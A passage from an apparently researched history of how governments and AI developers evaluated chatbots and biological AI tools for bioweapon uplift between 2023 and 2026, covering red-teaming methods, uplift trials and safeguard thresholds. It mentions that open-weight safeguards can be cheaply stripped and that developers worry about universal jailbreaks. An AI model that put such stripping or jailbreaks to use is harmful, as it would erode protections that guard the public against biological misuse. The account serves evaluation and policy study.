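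The models are also long out of date. UK AISI's later study of virology protocols, described in the first section, found that newer models gave a large and statistically clear uplift. In sharp contrast to RAND's exercise, its report about two years later, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, noted assessments that put models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Trials that put beginners into real laboratories came later still, and their results are disputed.

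### Four reports for the US government

Between February 2024 and March 2025 the US government received four substantial reports that dealt with the subject. They had very different origins.

The most alarming report came from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on 13 months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and other organisations. The State Department commissioned it in November 2022 for $250,000, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The first page carries a disclaimer that the views are not those of the department or the government, so headlines about a "government" warning of extinction were misleading.

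The Department of Homeland Security finished the 24-page CBRN report that Executive Order 14110 required in late April 2024 and released it on 21 June, as MeriTalk reported. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that her staff had talked to every major developer of large language models, as well as foreign allies, academics and policy institutes. Some of the government's information therefore came from the companies, as it had in 2023.

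The Commerce Department's report on open-weight models came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. NTIA published it as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on 30 July 2024. The fourth study, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, came out in March 2025, about two months after President Trump revoked the order that had called for it.

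Much of the apparent disagreement about chatbots is over timing. Gladstone was writing about where the technology was heading, and warned that advanced systems could "potentially" help design and even carry out catastrophic biological attacks. Its evidence was mostly the beliefs of people in the field, gathered in two hundred conversations. Such conversations are a good way to learn what insiders fear, but they can't replace measuring how much risk a model adds.

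Homeland Security's report described both present and future risk, so it is easy to quote on either side. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the department's warning that wide access to AI "may create novel risks" by making malicious actors better at conceiving and conducting CBRN attacks. Ten days after the report's release, Callahan told the Washington AI Network that AI "has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". The two statements are compatible because the warning was about future risk. Callahan wanted guidance in place before the danger arrived, and was less worried after working on the report than before.

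Callahan was calm mainly because the physical work was difficult. The assistant secretary told Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, that turning an idea into a weapon remained hard and involved many steps at which someone could stop it. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the department still saw laboratory access as a hurdle, but one that "cloud labs", which carry out experiments remotely for paying customers, might let someone avoid.

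NTIA made the strongest claim about existing models, and it was probably too strong. Its chapter *Public Safety* states that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on CBRN tasks over what people could find on the internet. A few paragraphs earlier, the agency had said it was unclear how open models compared with search engines. The footnote to the claim cites no uplift study and instead gives a possible counterexample, the protein-structure system AlphaFold. NTIA cited RAND's exercise several times elsewhere in the chapter, but an inconclusive result from two 2023 chatbots can't establish that no model available in July 2024 offered uplift. OpenAI's results, if anything, suggested some uplift.

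### Judgements on biological AI tools

Officials were less sure about the specialised tools, partly because nobody had run a comparable experiment with them. NTIA distinguished chatbots, which mostly spread existing information, from biological AI tools, which might produce new information. Comparing a tool's output with what is already on the internet, the standard way of judging a chatbot, could therefore miss what makes the tool worrying. The agency also argued that a sufficiently capable tool deserved attention whatever its size.

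Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that Homeland Security thought these tools lowered the barrier to designing new molecules, but found that some had high failure rates, produced false information or relied on doubtful data. The department expected further development to make them more accurate. These faults probably hinder novices more than expert groups, because a laboratory that can test a hundred designs can tolerate more errors than an amateur who can barely test one.

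The National Academies committee examined the tools in the most detail. It judged that existing tools could help design individual molecules, including toxins, but could give only limited help with changing an existing pathogen, because good data on what makes a pathogen more dangerous were scarce. It also judged that no tool could design a wholly new virus, because the data needed to train such a tool did not exist. In every case, someone would still have to make and test the design.

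The last of these judgements was partly out of date within six months. The committee had treated the design of any working virus as something for the future. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. The researchers had used a well-studied virus as a template, and viruses of this kind do not infect people, so the result is still a long way from a new human pathogen.

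### What the reports recommended

The recommendations differed much more than the findings. Harris and colleagues proposed a new federal agency to license advanced AI, legal liability for developers, and controls on the supply of chips. TIME reported that they also wanted Congress to outlaw training above a certain amount of computing power, and officials to consider "urgently" a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison for violations. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the magazine that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the limit on training, and it did not.

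Homeland Security's recommendations were nonbinding and favored guidance over laws. The department recommended keeping some sensitive biological and chemical data out of the public databases on which developers train AI, and writing standard test questions with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. It also called for a common framework for outsiders to red-team models before release, and more careful practices for releasing the code and weights of biological tools.

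The case for guidance came from what the companies had told the department. Assistant Secretary Callahan told the Washington AI Network that some had hired chemists and biologists to look for dangerous abilities, while others relied on their ordinary security staff. She told FedScoop that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". If so, two companies could sign the same pledge to test for biological risks in good faith and carry it out very differently.

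Gladstone and NTIA disagreed most directly about open-weight models. Both recognised that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from such a model (NTIA cited a case that cost less than $200) and that nobody can take a model back once its weights are public. Edouard Harris, one of Gladstone's founders, saw this as a reason to act early, because by the time a released model turned out to be dangerous "all you can do is just take the damage". NTIA thought the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions, which would also burden researchers and small companies. It concluded that the government should not restrict the availability of weights for now, as Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reported.

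NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary, perhaps by restricting access to models. As part of this, officials would measure how long open models take to match the abilities of the best closed ones (Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*). If the lag were a year, officials who found a dangerous ability in a new closed model would have about a year before open models matched it. The idea is sensible, but it only works if someone tests the closed models well and the government can make a decision before open models catch up.

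The National Academies committee also favoured monitoring over restrictions. It proposed an "if-then" approach, in which agencies would watch for particular developments, such as new datasets that could train a more dangerous tool, and reassess the risk if they appeared. It urged the government to invest in biological data and in AI for defence against outbreaks.

### The Seoul commitments

Governments asked companies for stronger promises before there was proof of uplift. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu AI in China.

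The main promise was that each company would set a threshold at which a severe risk from its model would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The company would explain how it had chosen the threshold, give examples of situations that would cross it, and check how close its models were. It would also describe its planned safeguards and what it would do if a model reached the threshold. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

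The Seoul commitments went well beyond the White House pledges of July 2023, which had not tied test results to decisions about release. Anthropic and OpenAI had already written similar frameworks, so for them the commitments mostly turned an existing policy into a promise to governments. Companies without a framework now had to write one. Each signatory was to publish its framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, but not all of them did.

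The commitments left the most important choice, where to set the threshold for biological misuse, to each company, and no regulator could fine a company for setting its threshold too high. Governments might still influence that choice, because companies were to consider outside evaluations, including by governments where appropriate, and to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. How much influence officials had depended on whether they had findings of their own to offer.

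In a joint statement on 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union gave as an example of a severe risk an AI system that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They did not say how much assistance would count as meaningful, a question OpenAI had also been unable to answer in January.

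## 2024 to 2025: Government testers examine models before release

Britain was already testing models by the time of the Seoul summit. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, AI companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release, and Britain had launched UK AISI to do it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for not leaving the work to companies. Developers had no common standard for their safety research, and tests that bear on national security require "very sensitive knowledge" that only governments have. The second reason is a strong one for biology, because a company can hire virologists but has no intelligence files on who has tried to obtain pathogens.

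UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published in February 2024, reported that the institute had about two dozen researchers. UK AISI had already started testing models before release, with chemical and biological misuse among its priorities.

### Britain's first results

UK AISI published its first results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments. The report covers five publicly available models, identified only by colours. The institute asked them more than 600 private questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and automating or outsourcing biological work. It also put questions from the same sets to people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question.

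Most of the models did about as well as the experts. One was slightly weaker, and another gave incomplete answers more often. The models had trouble writing code for laboratory robots and sometimes used functions that did not exist.

Two months later, NTIA told the president that no current model offered uplift over the internet. The British results don't strictly contradict this, because UK AISI had not tested any novices. But a chatbot that can match a PhD who has an hour and a search engine would probably give some help to a beginner who otherwise has only the search engine.

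The institute did not pronounce any model "safe" or "unsafe", and it gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

### The American agreements

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. The American partner was the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), later renamed CAISI. On 29 August it announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

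President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 made US AISI the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. It gave the institute 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The tests were to cover biological and chemical weapons, among other dangers.

The memorandum assigned classified testing for cyber threats to the National Security Agency and for nuclear and radiological threats to the Department of Energy. Plans for biological testing were less advanced. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and US AISI had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for classified tests for chemical and biological threats, and this deadline fell after the change of president.

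In November US AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Its members were to pool their specialists and conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

### Inside a biological evaluation

An evaluation starts with negotiations over access. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, UK AISI asked for both the version of a model that the public would get and a safeguards-off version. It wanted to switch the other safeguards on and off and to give the model extra training. It also asked to talk to the company's own testers and see their results.

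Companies did not always grant this much access. When Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that UK AISI had probably received only the shallowest access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This inference from silence is fairly weak, but the post also contrasted Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn safety filters down or off.

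Before a model arrives, UK AISI writes down its methods, scoring rules and a draft of the report, partly because there is little time later and partly to make clear in advance what the results will look like. It uses code names for the company and the exercise, and limits who can see the material. It also wants companies to promise not to log its questions, since a developer that kept them could learn what the test contains.

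Once testers have the model, they try it on a small practice set and fix any faults they find in their own instructions or software before running the full test. If they adjusted their methods on the real questions, the scores would be too high.

The fastest tests are sets of questions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* describes how UK AISI writes them. A question should sound like something a real user would ask, so questions in a novice's voice may contain a misconception that the model has to notice. The answer should not be easy to find by searching. Each question has a marking guide for correct, partly correct and incorrect answers, and the institute revises each question and its guide together two or three times.

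Models typically answer each question five times, and another AI model marks the answers. Human experts usually check this automatic grader by marking 50 answers per question set when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family. In the May 2024 tests, the grader rarely (less than 1% of the time) accepted an answer that experts had marked wrong, but it often disagreed with them about which answers were partly right.

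A model's test score means little without a human baseline, and baselines are easy to get wrong. When UK AISI paid people a fixed rate per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, some gave brief wrong answers to hard questions and moved on. A baseline built from such answers would make the AI look better than it is.

Short questions also can't show whether a model can plan a whole experiment. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes UK AISI's test for this, using the harmless example of genetically modifying a petunia to resist a pesticide. The model writes full instructions, which an automatic grader scores from 0 to 10 against an expert-written rubric. To earn a score, an answer must meet every requirement for that score and all lower ones. An answer that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail in the laboratory. The grader marks each answer ten times,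 and UK AISI takes the median.

The automatic grader rated 86% of the petunia plans from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI then gave a small sample of the "feasible" plans to human experts, who lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. Many of these plans described one component generically where the rubric required its name, and the automatic grader had accepted this. A lower score isn't necessarily a failing one, and a capable biologist might easily fill such a gap. Even so, human experts should check a figure like 86% before anyone relies on it.

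Testers can also give a model access to software, such as web search or programs for analysing DNA, and let it work as an agent. This is closer to how a determined person would use it.

UK AISI planned three tiers of testing, with the results determining how far testers go. The first tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If they show a worrying jump in ability, the institute spends another one to two weeks on tests that need more human effort. The deepest tier can include full red-teaming by experts and studies of human uplift, and can take several weeks. The tests that best measure real danger are therefore the least likely to fit into the days before a launch.

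### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the results of their first joint test on 19 November 2024. It covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released four weeks earlier, on 22 October. In December US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the results of a second test, of o1, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. For both models, the two institutes ran separate tests, compared results, and gave the developer their initial findings before release.

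UK AISI withheld its biology findings both times. The only published biology results come from the American institute, which used five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The questions did not directly concern weapons.

For two of the five parts, the human experts had been able to use outside tools, so US AISI gave the models programming tools for working with DNA. The experts, unlike the models, had also been allowed to skip questions. To make the comparison fairer, US AISI credited the experts with the score of a random guess on every question they skipped.

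| Question set | Number of questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with experts | o1 compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences (with tools) | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
| Planning DNA cloning (with tools) | 33 | Weaker | Weaker on a single try, about equal on the most common of 20 answers |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Scientific figures | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
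| Data tables | 244 | Similar | Similar |

The cloning set is too small to show much. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 33) ≈ 0.087

so a 95% confidence interval extends about 17 percentage points either side of the score. For the 600 sequence questions it extends only 4 points.

o1's improvement over 20 tries shows how much a result depends on the rules. Suppose a model picks the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong answers. It will usually be wrong on a single try, but the right answer will usually be the most common of 20. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same thing 20 times. The institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they acknowledged that this could understate what the models could do.

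US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 and the other models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the answer options had been helping the models. But many of o1's mistakes were tiny, such as answering 380 when the correct length was 379, an error that matters for some uses and not others.

The early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and they had to build workarounds. The table therefore does not establish that o1 knew less biology than Claude. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, which was useful for measuring ability but meant that the testers had not examined the product people would use.

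Neither test comes close to estimating biological risk. US AISI was "uncertain" how o1's abilities would translate into real-world danger, and wanted studies of people working in laboratories. The withheld British findings may have been more relevant, but outsiders can't judge them. UK AISI said in a review of its first year that its results often contain sensitive material. This is a good reason to keep some details secret, but it doesn't seem to rule out publishing a general conclusion.

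### British results after 2024

A fuller picture of the British testing came in December 2025, when UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best models now scored up to 60% higher than biology PhDs on the institute's open-ended biology questions. This is a relative figure. The experts had scored 38%, so the best models scored about

38% × 1.6 ≈ 61%

and still got a lot wrong. In 2022 models had scored about 40% below the experts, or roughly 23%.

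The gains in practical advice matter more for misuse. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, who scored 44%. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts for the first time on questions with photographs, such as those of bacterial colonies. Recognising a problem by sight is part of tacit knowledge, and a beginner may not know how to describe what is in the dish. A model that can analyse a photograph removes some of this difficulty.

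In late 2024, models first wrote feasible protocols for UK AISI's long tasks, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were feasible. It also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help, which later trials examined more closely.

The models' clearest weakness was in designing plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could find the necessary sequences in online databases without being told which ones to look for. But they struggled to complete a design, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. A trained biologist might spot and fix such an error, but a novice probably would not.

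That finding covers models released up to October 2025 and is probably out of date. UK AISI has published little since then that would show whether it still holds. Its *Updates on AISI's work*, which runs to late October 2026, lists several 2026 tests of the cyber abilities of named models, but only two posts labelled chemistry and biology. Both appeared on 26 October 2026 and deal with biological AI tools.

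The first, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), tested whether coding agents can rebuild such tools. The researchers gave four AI models the training data for a published tool and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing it. The models had no internet access and 12 hours on a single graphics processor, and they made three attempts under each condition. The researchers then compared the rebuilt tool with the original on one measure of performance.

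- The simplest of the three tools designs molecules, and its makers have never released its code. All four models matched it to within about 2% on average. They did so even when they had seen only the abstract.
- The second, ProteinMPNN, designs protein sequences. With the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's score and the other three models averaged between 77% and 92%.
- No model clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol got scores near 100%, but only by looking up known structures instead of training a tool.

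The average attempt cost between $13 and $31. This makes it harder for developers to control a simple tool by keeping its code private, particularly because two of the four models were open-weight. But Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied the training data, which an outsider might not have. They measured only selected functions, and the molecule test mainly checked whether the designs were chemically valid, not whether they were good. They also found moderate evidence that the models had memorized parts of the two tools whose code is public.

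The government testers had also hoped to test Claude Fable 5, but the model refused. A developer's safeguards can limit even a government institute's measurements if the institute has no version of the model with the safeguards off.

The second project tried to make open-weight biological tools safer by removing viral proteins from their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models that performed worse on tasks involving viral proteins but no worse on other proteins. UK AISI warned that further training might undo the protection.

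### Testers without a veto

The institutes could test only what companies chose to show them. *Under the radar* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised evaluations for being voluntary and subject to company discretion. It found that their quality was inconsistent and that evaluators without existing ties to a company had limited access.

Lack of time also limited the testing. Both joint tests took place during what the institutes called "a limited period of access", and the institutes expected real users to find ways of getting more out of the models than the tests did. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model to gain time, but nobody had settled how similar it would need to be. Short testing periods may have become a bigger problem as models got better at long tasks. In mid-2026, UK AISI reported that how capable agents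 appear changes when they can use more computing power than standard tests allow.

The developer also decided what to do with the results. Neither institute could delay a release, and both joint reports carry a disclaimer that the findings do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". UK AISI thought the science was too new for tests to serve as certification. That was probably right, but it left officials with no agreed score at which they would advise a company to stop. UK AISI had begun to define its own capability thresholds and hoped eventually to specify in advance which results would cross them.

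### Draft guidance and new names

The American institute also tried to influence companies' own tests. US AISI's *Guidelines* (2024) introduces NIST AI 800-1, a draft guide for developers on managing the risk that people deliberately misuse their models. The first draft came out in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, with comments open until 15 March.

Under the guidance, a developer should work out how people might misuse a model before building it, decide how much risk it will accept, and protect the weights from theft. It should then measure the risk, hold back release until it has dealt with that risk, watch for misuse afterwards, and publish what it has done. The second draft added specific advice on chemical and biological misuse and put more weight on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. Uplift studies make the same comparison.

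AI 800-1 has the same gap as the Seoul commitments, because it leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. It is also voluntary. Within days of the second draft, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for such guidance. NIST's notices through December 2026 include the second draft but no final version.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025, and both kept biology in their remit. When UK AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February, ministers said it would concentrate on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. In practice its focus narrowed less than the announcement suggested, since it continued to study subjects such as whether chatbots misinform voters.

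The American change went further. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick re-established US AISI as CAISI in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the testing, but was to focus on "demonstrable" risks, including those to biosecurity. It also took on the job of assessing rival countries' AI systems and their possible security flaws. It still needed the companies' consent to access unreleased American models, including under the further agreements it signed in May 2026.

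## 2025 to 2026: Developers switch on stronger biological safeguards

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced that a new model might be able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. None had proof that it could, but the models were now doing too well on the companies' own tests for the companies to keep arguing that their models were too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by turning on the safeguards they had promised for more capable models.

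### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 researchers published a test on which chatbots beat virologists. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC (Chow, 2025, *New Lab Partner*). Its questions cover practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which include images (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score is evidence of knowledge an attacker could use, but not of an ability to carry out an attack.

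Virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own declared areas of expertise. TIME reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told the magazine that the results were a little unnerving, because almost anyone could now consult a non-judgmental AI virology expert.

An expert score of 22.1% sounds terrible, but the marking is harsh. In the version Anthropic uses, each question contains several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for choosing all the correct ones and none of the others. Suppose a question has five statements and the test-taker judges each one independently. Someone who is right about 74% of statements, and someone who is right about 85% of them, would score

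0.74⁵ ≈ 22%

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%

So o3 may have been clearly better than the virologists without knowing anything like twice as much.

Tests like this stopped being useful for showing that a model was safe. By May 2025, Anthropic considered the VCT saturated because even its previous model had beaten the experts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* showed that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk were saturated too. Critics also doubt that such scores measure real danger.

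### Anthropic's acquisition-planning trial

Nobody uses a chatbot during the VCT, so it can't measure uplift. Anthropic tried to measure uplift directly and published the result in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.)

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 contractors up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the main steps an attacker would have to complete.

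| Group | Average score | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the first threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out danger.

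The statistics support that caution. If the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, the standard error of each average is about 6.6 points. The standard error of the ratio, on a logarithmic scale, is then

√((6.6 ÷ 25)² + (6.6 ÷ 63)²) ≈ 0.28

which makes any true uplift between about 1.4 and 4.4 compatible with the result. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the range is roughly 1.7 to 3.7. Both ranges include 2.8.

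No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5 in this trial. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible gain was 75 points. The trial could fail to clear a model, but it could not show that a model had added significant risk by Anthropic's definition.

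Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented the trial as an update to RAND's finding of no significant difference. The trial tested newer models, but its method has the same limitation as RAND's, since participants only wrote plans. Anthropic itself called such trials much weaker than real-world evidence.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. It seems to have left out older work, because OpenAI had run its GPT-4 experiment the year before.

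### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level it had described in 2023 without a biological test. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model now crosses the threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in acquiring, making or using CBRN weapons, compared with what they could achieve using the tools of 2023.

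The rest of the evidence was mixed. Anthropic treated a score below 50% on two long virology tasks as reassuring and a score above 80% as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other when allowed five attempts. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27. Two earlier Claude models had beaten them on 18. Deloitte's testers thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the acquisition process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

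Anthropic never concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Its policy required the stronger protections unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and it could no longer show this for Opus 4. The company reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary. That September, it said the size of the biological risk was still a subject of "healthy debate within Anthropic".

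For its ASL-3 decision, Anthropic relied on its own tests and on outside specialists, mainly Deloitte and SecureBio, and did not list government testing among its reasons. By contrast, it left all nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gave the company only high-level results and guidance. For chemical weapons, it drew on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. Anthropic later wrote that it had "benefited immensely" from working with CAISI and UK AISI, and that governments know more about attackers' plans and intentions. That knowledge may have influenced its threat model, but Anthropic did not connect it to the ASL-3 decision.

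### OpenAI's first "High" model

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, reducing its four levels to two. A model is now rated High in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI counts assistance as counterfactual if it goes beyond what the novice could have got with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

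Comparing new models with a fixed point in the past helps developers detect small improvements that add up to a large one. If they compared each model with whatever was already available, no single model might appear to add much. However, a fixed baseline does not show how much danger a particular release adds when similar models already exist.

OpenAI may release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The definition of Critical is close to the 2023 version, except that enabling anyone to create a known threat no longer counts. OpenAI must still stop developing a model rated Critical, and the halt now lasts until it has specified suitable protections. Helping an expert with a known threat, which counted as Medium in 2023, no longer has its own level.

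Before releasing its first High model, OpenAI predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, that upcoming models would reach that threshold. It argued that waiting for an attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable. It had already put early versions of those safeguards on o3.

A month later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run software, and treated it as High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models had been close to the High threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model past it.

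ChatGPT agent's improvements over earlier models were small. On 350 unpublished virology questions, it did no better than they did, although all of the models beat the human average of 40%. It was better than OpenAI's other models at finding faults in laboratory protocols, but worse than the typical PhD scientist. Its clearest gain was on ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, where it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

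OpenAI also had seven experts try the model without safeguards for three to five hours each. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could help people considerably, especially graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. A determined novice might eventually get past such errors, but this is far from evidence that many would.

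In a separate test, people without a background in biology took a one-hour quiz using search engines and then another using ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. Each quiz covered one of two biological agents.

| Quiz | Average without ChatGPT agent | Average with ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Second agent | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI tested whether the gain was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, its definition of a large effect, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. The opposite test, whether the gain was smaller than 0.6, would have given p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The quizzes are therefore decent evidence against a large effect, at least on written answers, although non-significant results are often weak evidence, as in RAND's exercise. The quizzes can't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or the safeguards withheld it.

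OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI early access to test the safeguards, and it fixed flaws that UK AISI found. These government testers had no role in the decision to designate the model High. OpenAI said it based the designation on the model's gradual improvement and the severity of the possible harm.

The biggest change, as the forum post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out, was that OpenAI's case for a model's safety now depended on its safeguards. Previously, the company could also argue that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised the precautionary decision.

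### Google's early warning

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each level on a group of early-warning tests, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The threshold is meant to alert Google before a model becomes dangerous, though a model that crosses it may already have reached the critical level.

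Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level. On 1 August 2025, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for a more powerful version. Google had found that Deep Think may have reached the alert threshold for "CBRN Uplift Level 1", according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. In The Decoder's summary, a model at this level could provide enough technical knowledge to "significantly aid low-resourced actors".

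Google's alert for Deep Think was a weaker finding than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, since an alert is only a reason to investigate. The "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and earlier models triggered the review under Google's own framework. The Decoder's report does not mention a government test as a reason for the review.

The three announcements should not be counted as independent discoveries. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's tests appeared in safety documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI also modelled some of its internal reports on Anthropic's and took some of its criteria for choosing risks from Meta. SecureBio has since won a CAISI contract, so a future government finding may not be fully independent of the companies' findings either.

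### How the safeguards work

Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period, which OpenAI put at weeks or months. Neither company therefore tries very hard to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. Their main concern is a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets past the protections on many questions.

SecureBio compiled lists of dangerous biological topics, and several developers used them to filter their training data, much as the MIT group had recommended in 2023. Filtering reduces the amount of dangerous information that a model learns and could later give to users.

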